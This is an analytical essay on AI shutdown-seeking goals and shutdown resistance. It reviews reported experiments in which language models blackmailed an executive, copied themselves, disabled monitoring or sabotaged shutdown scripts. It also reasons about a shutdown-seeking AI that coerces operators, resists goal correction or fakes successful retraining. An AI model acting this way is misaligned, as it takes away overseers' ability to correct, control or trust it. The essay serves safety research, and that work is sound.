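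Thorstad thinks the assumption behind the theorem is implausible. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This argument is convincing, and it helps defenders of a shutdown goal, because their AI would probably recognise an unfamiliar off switch. But such an AI could also learn that people unplug machines that frighten them, which could give it a reason to make threats.

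### An agent that stays beside the switch

Training could also produce an agent that values getting close to shutdown so much that it never shuts down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* traces this to training AIs on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People who want a robot to switch itself off will prefer a clip of it walking towards the switch to one of it walking away, because they expect it to reach the switch. A common method of learning from such choices assumes that people judged only what happened in the clip, so it treats walking towards the switch as good in itself.

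Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who wrote the paper, describe the learned reward as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state reflects the rewards that can follow from it. The number β (beta) measures how far the learning method has confused the two, from 0 for no confusion to 1 for treating value as the whole reward. (Rescaling the learned reward makes no difference.)

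The main example has three states. The agent begins in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through a halfway state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large positive reward. It then returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before setting off again. The best policy is to keep making the trip. But the halfway state has a high value because it leads to the goal, so even a small β can make it look rewarding. The agent then stays there forever and gets an average true reward of −1, the worst possible.

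Shutdown is an extreme case because the agent can reach it only once. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for shutting down but also, by mistake, 0.5 for every step it spends within reach of the switch. If each step is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, staying there for ever is worth 50, so the agent shuts down. If each step is worth only 0.1 per cent less, staying is worth 500, so the agent never shuts down and would have a reason to stop anyone else from pressing the switch.

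The paper presents the shutdown case as a hypothetical, but it also describes an agent that got stuck in a similar way. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. It had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level would end the game. The reward function gave it credit for being high on the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

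Goldstein and Robinson's proposal largely avoids this, because it rewards the button press itself. But an AI that starts far from the button may take a long time to find it by chance, and designers often speed up training by adding small rewards for progress. Those rewards could bring the problem back.

### Assumptions that the doubters want defended

Thorstad accepts that some AIs resist shutdown in some situations. But he disputes the claim that it would be hard to build a competent AI that accepts shutdown when continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

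An AI may have many goals at once, so people who argue for this claim on the grounds that staying on is useful have to explain how the AI weighs its goals against each other. They also have to explain why the prospect of catastrophe wouldn't change its mind, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an AI might have. An AI that cared nothing for human welfare could ignore this, but that is a strong assumption and needs its own defence.

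Thornley's theorem about the button has a similar gap, because it leaves out what the AI would learn from a request to stop. People who urgently ask an AI to shut down probably know of some danger. If the AI cares about that danger, the request may make it want to shut down. Thorstad says that ruling this out requires assuming that the AI will be badly confused about what people want, or will largely not care, even when they say it emphatically.

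The case against a shutdown goal makes a comparable assumption, that nothing else the AI has learned would restrain it. But designers would probably start with a model that had already learned to be helpful and to avoid hurting people. The AI might refuse to threaten anyone if that earlier training remained stronger than its wish for shutdown, but the new training might weaken that restraint. Conitzer's failsafe also requires the AI to put shutdown above ordinary work, so the designers would have to make it rank restraint first, shutdown second and work third, which is a good deal harder than giving it one simple goal.

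### Blackmail and sabotage by language models

The best evidence on whether trained systems will act against people who obstruct them comes from tests on language models. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm (reviewed in Chin 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. When the researchers left the models no other way to pursue their assigned goal, several, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown.

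Most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or similar acts in at least some tests. Telling them not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning. The researchers stressed that the dilemmas were artificial and that they hadn't seen such behaviour in ordinary use.

Later models do far better on the original test. Chin reports that Anthropic cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and that its more recent models have blackmail rates at or close to zero. However, Anthropic's researchers found other misbehaviour in high-stakes tests, including secret tampering with code and helping a user to commit fraud. Chin concludes that a model trained out of one bad behaviour will express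 the same motive through another. That goes further than the evidence, because helping with somebody else's fraud may have nothing to do with protecting the model's own goals. Still, a model that no longer resorts to blackmail in the test may be unsafe in other ways.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found lower rates in OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When o1 was given a strongly worded goal and found messages about its replacement, it tried to copy itself elsewhere in about 2 per cent of tests. It tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests, and in less than 1 per cent when the researchers removed the strong wording.

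Palisade Research, another testing group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that in the first trials, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. A larger version covered 13 models, and Thorstad gives resistance rates of 88 to 95 per cent for the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

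Thorstad and Chin disagree about how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown under the strongest instruction, which said that shutdown takes priority over everything else. Thorstad gives 2 per cent and Chin about 90 per cent. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, so the figures may come from different versions of the test, but both need checking before use.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the experiment with a stricter measure. It counted a model as complying only if the model asked for the next problem straight away, so even a quick look at the shutdown script counted as a failure. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

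| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7 per cent |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84 per cent |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and this is how to comply | 100 per cent |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100 per cent |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100 per cent |

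The clearer instructions also worked every time for o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that it had been unclear to the models which instruction took priority, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. The possibility of a trick often came up in Gemini's reasoning. In the version with an advance warning, its reasoning in 89 per cent of failures included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

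A commenter on the post instead preferred the explanation that the models saw that staying on would help them finish but gave more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning could be specific to the maths task and needn't reflect any general wish to stay on. On either view, the models interfered with an off switch to complete a task that people had given them. The argument about a shutdown-seeking AI also depends on what a system will do for its goal, and doesn't require it to have an instinct for survival or for death.

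The results on permanence are less clear. According to Chin, Palisade found more resistance when models learned that they would never run again. Google DeepMind found no resistance when its instructions were clear, even when Gemini expected to be wiped. A model may care more about a permanent shutdown when its instructions are vague, but this is weak evidence that an AI seeking shutdown would care whether it was permanent.

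### What carries over to an AI that wants to be off

All of these experiments tested whether models would avoid shutdown, so their rates can't tell us how often a model would seek it. In the last row of Gemini's table, it had finished its work and let itself be shut down every time. That is evidence that it didn't mind, which is some way from wanting it. (The experiments on neutral agents likewise measure how little a model will give up to influence shutdown, in either direction.)

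The readiness to coerce people is more likely to carry over to an AI that wants to be shut down. In the blackmail scenario, an executive is blocking the model's goal, and the model has damaging information about the executive and no harmless alternative. Some capable models have used blackmail in this scenario. Operators who refuse to shut down the AI would be in the executive's position, and the AI could follow the same reasoning even though its goal is different.

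The published blackmail rates might be too low for an AI that wants to be shut down, because it wouldn't be deterred by the risk that a frightened executive would switch it off at once. They might also be too high, because the researchers deliberately removed the harmless options, whereas Goldstein and Robinson would always leave the AI the option of honest work. Recent training against blackmail should also help, provided that teaching a model to want shutdown doesn't undo it.

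### A direct test

Researchers could test the argument directly by changing the goal in the blackmail scenario. They would tell the model that its highest goal is to be shut down, give the executive the only switch, and have the executive promise to use it once the model has dealt with a week of email. The model would find out about the affair as before. In a comparison group, the model would need the same executive's approval for something unrelated, such as a report. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether a wish for shutdown makes blackmail more likely than any other blocked goal does.

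They could then change one thing at a time.

| Change to the scenario | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The executive grants any polite request for shutdown | Whether the model uses threats when it doesn't need them |
| The honest work takes ten weeks | Whether longer tasks make threats more likely |
| The executive answers threats with a slow shutdown | Whether delay deters them |
| The model learns of a backup in another building | Whether it tries to make its shutdown permanent |
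| The switch turns out to be disconnected | Whether it wants a press or a shutdown |

A model that is only told to seek shutdown may be role-playing, and its ordinary training may override the instruction. The researchers would also need a second version of the test, in which they train the goal into the model and check whether it suspects it is being tested. They should run both versions in a closed simulation, because a model that passes the tests in the first few rows might fail a later one.

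A simpler experiment could add a harmful exit to the grid worlds. Jena and colleagues' penalised agents took the nearest door, but no door did any damage. Suppose a harmless exit is ten steps away and one that destroys another agent's property is three steps away. With a penalty of 0.69 per step, taking the harmful exit reduces the agent's total penalty by about 4.8, so the agent should take it unless the designers penalise the damage by more than that.

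## Whether a shutdown goal merely replaces one misaligned goal with another

An AI that harms people because that is the quicker way to get shut down is pursuing its goal without caring who gets hurt, like many other imagined AIs. One commenter on the 2023 draft by Goldstein and Robinson called their proposal "basically the alignment problem all over again". On this view, the AI still wants something that people don't want, and it still treats them only as a means to get it.

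Goldstein and Robinson accept that the AI will have a final goal "that we do not share". Because shutdown is its only final goal, the AI treats people as means to it. Goldstein and Robinson argue, however, that this goal is much less dangerous than most misaligned goals.

### Three wrong goals compared

Suppose one AI wants as many staples as possible. The designers of a second AI meant it to serve human welfare but got the goal slightly wrong, so it maximises how satisfied people say they are. A third wants to be shut down.

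Small errors in the welfare goal can matter a great deal, even though it sounds like the best of the three. Holtman (2019) expects that a utility function encoding moral or legal constraints will probably contain loopholes, and that an agent may exploit them in ways nobody foresaw. Slime Mold Time Mold imagines a postal AI that must minimise average delivery time and kills everyone so that nobody sends parcels. The welfare AI might likewise find it easier to frighten people into saying they are satisfied than to help them.

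| | Wants staples | Serves welfare, but slightly wrong | Wants shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for resources | Unlimited | Very large, since it can always raise somebody's score | Small if it can reach a working switch, possibly large if it can't |
| Action after success | Makes more staples | Goes on managing people's lives | None, because it is off |
| Response to being turned off | Resists, because it would make fewer staples | Resists if it expects scores to fall without it | Welcomes it |
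| Response to having its goal changed | Resists | Resists if it expects the new goal to produce lower scores | Resists if the change makes shutdown less likely or slower |

The shutdown goal has a further advantage as AIs become more capable. With more power, the welfare AI's mistake can affect more people, whereas the shutdown-seeking AI can usually get itself shut down more easily.

But whether an AI with a shutdown goal seeks resources depends on its access to the off switch. If it can turn itself off whenever it wants, it is the safest of the three but does no work. If people withhold the switch to make it useful, it may want money, computers and influence as much as the other two do, and people can't deter it by threatening to turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson are therefore right that the goal is safer in itself, but people lose part of that safety when they put the AI to work.

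### Resisting a change of goal

Soares and colleagues require a corrigible AI to accept both shutdown and changes to its preferences. Holtman treats accepting shutdown as the most basic consequence of letting authorised people change an agent's utility function. A shutdown-seeking AI wants people to turn it off, but Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may resist having its shutdown goal removed, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

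The AI judges any change by the goal it has now. Suppose it expects a 90 per cent chance of eventual shutdown if it keeps that goal. If staff retrain it to care only about its work, it will stop looking for ways to shut down, and the chance will fall to 20 per cent. By its present goal, that is a loss of 70 percentage points, so the AI has a strong reason to pretend that the retraining has worked, or to interfere with it.

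The AI would also resist small corrections to its goal. Suppose the staff discover that it has been frightening people and want to add "without harming anyone" to the goal. If that would cut its chance of shutdown from 90 to 85 per cent, the AI has a reason to keep the old wording. Most corrections that make the goal safer rule out some route to shutdown, so most of them make shutdown less likely.

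Still, people can overcome this resistance more easily than the staples AI's, because the staples AI also resists being turned off. They can turn the shutdown-seeking AI off and replace it with a version they saved before giving it the goal. An AI that wants only its current run to end won't mind, but one that wants permanent shutdown and regards the saved version as itself may try to prevent the replacement before it is turned off. Retraining is harder than replacement because the model has to run during training, which gives it a chance to influence the result.

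Goldstein and Robinson argue that their approach doesn't need corrigibility, since people can always stop the AI and start over. That is reasonable for a fault that people notice in time. Starting over helps less when a hospital or a power company depends on the AI, because people then have to change its goal while keeping it working.

Resistance to change may also have a benefit. Goldstein and Robinson admit that an AI might lose its wish for shutdown, as people sometimes lose a desire on a whim or deliberately get rid of one when fighting an addiction. An AI that protects its goal would try to prevent this, and would also resist a company that wanted to remove the failsafe to get more work out of the AI. This resistance is useful if the designers got the goal right, but it makes a mistake harder to fix.

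### Whether anyone able to build it could do better

A critic in the discussion under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* argued that people with enough control over an AI's values to make the shutdown goal safe could "probably just align it outright". Zhang replied that full alignment, meaning an AI that pursues whatever humanity would want on reflection, is extremely complicated. The critic then made a narrower argument that is harder to answer.

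1. A wish for shutdown is safe only if the AI will shut down without building successors, killing anyone or doing other serious damage.
2. Designers therefore need a way to make an AI achieve one concrete result without harmful side effects.
3. If they have such a method, it will also work for a useful result.
4. They can then make the AI care directly about the useful task, and don't need to make it want shutdown and withhold it.

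If this is right, a shutdown goal is either unsafe or unnecessary. Commenting on the 2023 draft, Gwern made the related complaint that such proposals often "pass the buck" by assuming a component that designers could build only if they had already solved the hard problem.

Zhang disputes the third step because he expects immediate shutdown to be an unusually easy case. He said he would have to think more about whether this intuition was justified. He points out that designers who want an AI to be neutral about shutdown keep accidentally making it want shutdown, so wanting shutdown must be a fairly simple goal.

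The accidents are good evidence that a wish for shutdown is easy to produce. But the agent Soares and colleagues accidentally produced would do damage to get its button pressed, and the argument requires an AI that won't. Zhang also says his scheme is meant for a situation where designers can make an AI pursue the goal they choose but can't reliably stop it from killing people along the way. An AI whose goal is shutdown may then kill people too, unless shutdown is a special case.

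Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, a page on a website about AI alignment, warns that the problem "probably seems deceptively trivial". It asks for a utility function that would make an intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else. A rock meets that description, so the page adds two requirements:

- With a different utility function, the same agent would competently make paperclips.
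- The agent shuts down safely even if it can bring about any outcome at all in a single action.

The second requirement is hard to meet. Suppose an agent can choose any outcome, including one where it is off and people carry on as usual, and one where it is off and a machine has used all the matter in the universe to keep it off. If its utility function rewards only certainty of staying off, it will choose the outcome with the machine, because that makes staying off more certain. Making the agent indifferent to every outcome doesn't help, because its behaviour is then undefined and could still be harmful.

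A commenter on the Arbital page suggests limiting the goal, so that the AI only needs a particular shutdown routine to have a more than 99.999 per cent chance of running. The AI would then have no reason to pursue the last thousandth of a per cent, but the goal doesn't restrict how it reaches the threshold. The commenter adds that the AI might get around the goal by copying itself.

Whether Zhang or his critic is right therefore depends on the third step, which holds only if the AI has a reliable switch within reach. An AI beside such a switch needs to change nothing outside its own machine, so "press it and do nothing else" is a complete and harmless plan. A useful task such as developing a drug takes months and has to affect the world, so its side effects are much harder to limit. Zhang is therefore right about an AI that has the switch, at least if it wants only its current run to end.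 The critic is right when people withhold the switch, because the AI then has to change the world to reach it, and shutdown becomes a task much like any other. This is also the case in which the AI does useful work.

Goldstein offered another reason to think the goal is easy to give an AI. Some AI agents take their goals in ordinary English, and he thought "your goal is to be shut down" was better defined than "promote human flourishing", though he said the details could cause trouble. An agent that understands English may still take an instruction too literally. In an example from the paper, people ask an AI to get milk from the corner store, which has run out. The AI buys milk elsewhere, sells it to the store and buys it back. Goldstein and Robinson note that recent language models have some common sense about such requests, but wouldn't rely on that alone for safety.

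This reason supports the critic's case more than Goldstein's. If a model understands and follows the instruction "shut down without harming anyone", it will probably also understand and follow "write this program without harming anyone". In Google DeepMind's experiments, clear instructions were enough to make Gemini accept shutdown every time, without giving it a desire to be shut down.

Designers could instead train a model to want shutdown, but Gwern doubted that a few lessons with a button would be enough. Gato, a DeepMind model that learned many different tasks, would learn to press the button only in the setting where this earned a reward. In any other setting, it would quickly detect the difference and carry on as usual. If so, a general wish for shutdown would require training across many kinds of work, and designers would need the same broad training to make a model do that work harmlessly.

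### Withheld shutdown as a threat

The same critic objected that withholding shutdown until the AI has done its work is a threat, and that a clever enough AI might refuse on principle to give in to it.

Suppose the AI counts never having been built as 0, a year of work followed by shutdown as −1, and being kept running indefinitely as −10. Once it exists, working is clearly better than refusing. But the critic has in mind an agent that follows logical decision theory, a family of views that includes functional decision theory. Such an agent may refuse so that developers who predict the refusal never build it. The table assumes that developers build every AI that would work and, by mistake, 5 per cent of those that would refuse.

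| How the AI chooses | Value of working | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes its existence as given | −1 | −10 | Works |
| Chooses a policy that developers try to predict | −1 | −0.5 | Refuses |
| The same, but also values having been created at 1 | 0 | −0.45 | Works |

In the second row, the AI refuses as long as there is less than a 10 per cent chance that developers would build an AI that refuses. The objection is weakest here, because today's developers can't predict an AI's policy that precisely, and if an AI refused, they would probably train another rather than give up. If a company would build the AI anyway, the AI has no reason to refuse.

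The last row uses Zhang's suggestion that designers could make the AI value having been created, even though it wants to shut down. The critic replied that designers had more and more to instil, since the AI now had to want shutdown without dangerous side effects, want the task somewhat less than shutdown, and be happy to have been created. The complaint is fair, because the proposal's main attraction was a simple goal.

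Zhang also said that if the AI is doing decision theory at all, people have already failed and should want it to shut down instead of working. The critic answered that even "I must finish this task so that they will shut me down" is decision theory, and that an AI might not need to be very capable to reason its way to refusing. Zhang's best reply is that the shutdown goal acts as a tripwire. If the AI becomes clever enough to refuse and can also solve the puzzle that lets it out, it shuts down, and people lose only its work. He accepted that it might instead kill people or build successors that do, but wasn't convinced that this was likely.

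An AI with an ordinary decision theory can also refuse to work. Running an idle system costs money, so a company whose AI stops working would probably rather switch it off and use the machines for something else. If the AI would otherwise have to work for a year before being shut down, and it expects the company to give up after a month, it will refuse because that gets it shut down sooner.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares this kind of motivation to training a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog respond to treats, but only while it thinks obeying is the best way to get food. A hungry dog is less helpful than a well-fed one if the trainer can't see it or there is spilled food nearby. An AI that badly wants shutdown may similarly work well on tasks people can check, but look for another way to get shut down during research they can't.

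Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft describes a goal that might avoid the threat altogether. The AI's goal would be to shut down if it developed a dangerous capability, which they interpret as "either do not develop the dangerous capability, or shut down". An AI that can't hack already meets this goal, so people aren't withholding anything it wants, and it has no reason to learn to hack.

But an AI with this conditional goal gets nothing from a promise of shutdown, so designers would have to give it some other reason to work. The goal is also never finished while the AI stays on. If the AI thinks a planned upgrade might teach it to hack and that its shutdown might then fail, it has a reason to resist the upgrade. The draft describes designing such a conditional reward as a challenge, and the published paper leaves the idea out.

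### The goal as an alarm

The critic thought bargaining with the AI for work definitely wouldn't succeed, but that the shutdown goal might serve as a fire alarm. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable AIs that wanted only to shut themselves down. If one succeeded, the developers would know that more capable systems were too dangerous to use until aligned. Zhang agreed that this plan was better than his own and needed fewer assumptions, since it didn't require getting any work out of the AI.

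Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI is dangerously capable. A dangerous AI has an 80 per cent chance of shutting itself down, and one that isn't dangerous has a 5 per cent chance of doing so through some fault in the barrier. A shutdown then raises the probability of danger to 64 per cent, and no shutdown lowers it to about 2 per cent. If training often fails to instil the goal, so that a dangerous AI shuts itself down only 40 per cent of the time, the probability of danger is 47 per cent after a shutdown and nearly 7 per cent without one, so a shutdown is still a useful warning but the absence of one is much less reassuring.

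One reader asked what would happen if a "mesaoptimizer", a part of the AI that has developed its own goal in training, became dangerous before the AI as a whole did. That part might not want to shut down, so the alarm would not go off. The same reader doubted that the alarm would ultimately work, because a very capable AI could still do enormous damage before it shut down. The alarm is therefore most useful if developers increase capability in small steps and keep the AI away from anything it could destroy. Another reader objected that if an AI is weak enough for the alarm to be safe, people could switch it off themselves. They would first have to notice that it had become dangerous, and the alarm is meant for cases where they don't.

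### A mind that wishes not to exist

A commenter on the Meeseeks post opposed the approach on moral grounds. The commenter thought that creating a mind that wishes not to exist might be fine, but might also be as terrible as creating someone in constant extreme suffering. Zhang added this to his list of potential issues as a concern if the AI has conscious experiences, which he hoped it wouldn't.

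He suspected that most of the intuition came from comparing the AI with suicidal people, and that its wish to be shut down was probably no different from any other unmet goal. People often wish to die because they are in pain or despair. Designers can reward an AI for shutting down without giving it pain or despair, just as a person can enjoy a party and still want to go home.

Expected-utility theory partly supports Zhang. An AI that scores −1 for running and 0 for being off makes the same choices as one that scores 0 for running and 1 for being off. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it finds running unpleasant or just finds being off attractive. Nor can a designer rule out suffering because the AI is calm and cooperative, or by using positive rewards instead of negative ones.

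The objection is stronger against withholding shutdown than against the wish to be shut down. People would be giving the AI one overriding wish and then refusing to grant it so that the AI would work for them. If the AI's preferences matter morally, this could be wrong even if the AI never suffered, on the view that frustrating someone's deepest wish harms them in itself. Giving the AI a working off switch would meet most of that concern, but the AI would then use the switch instead of working.

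Slime Mold Time Mold considers whether the AI might resent its makers and want revenge. They argue that this assumes an instinct for self-preservation and a desire for revenge that nobody gave it, and that the AI will be too busy destroying itself. But an AI can't be busy destroying itself if people prevent it from shutting down, and a model trained on human writing may have learned resentment from the many accounts of people held against their will.
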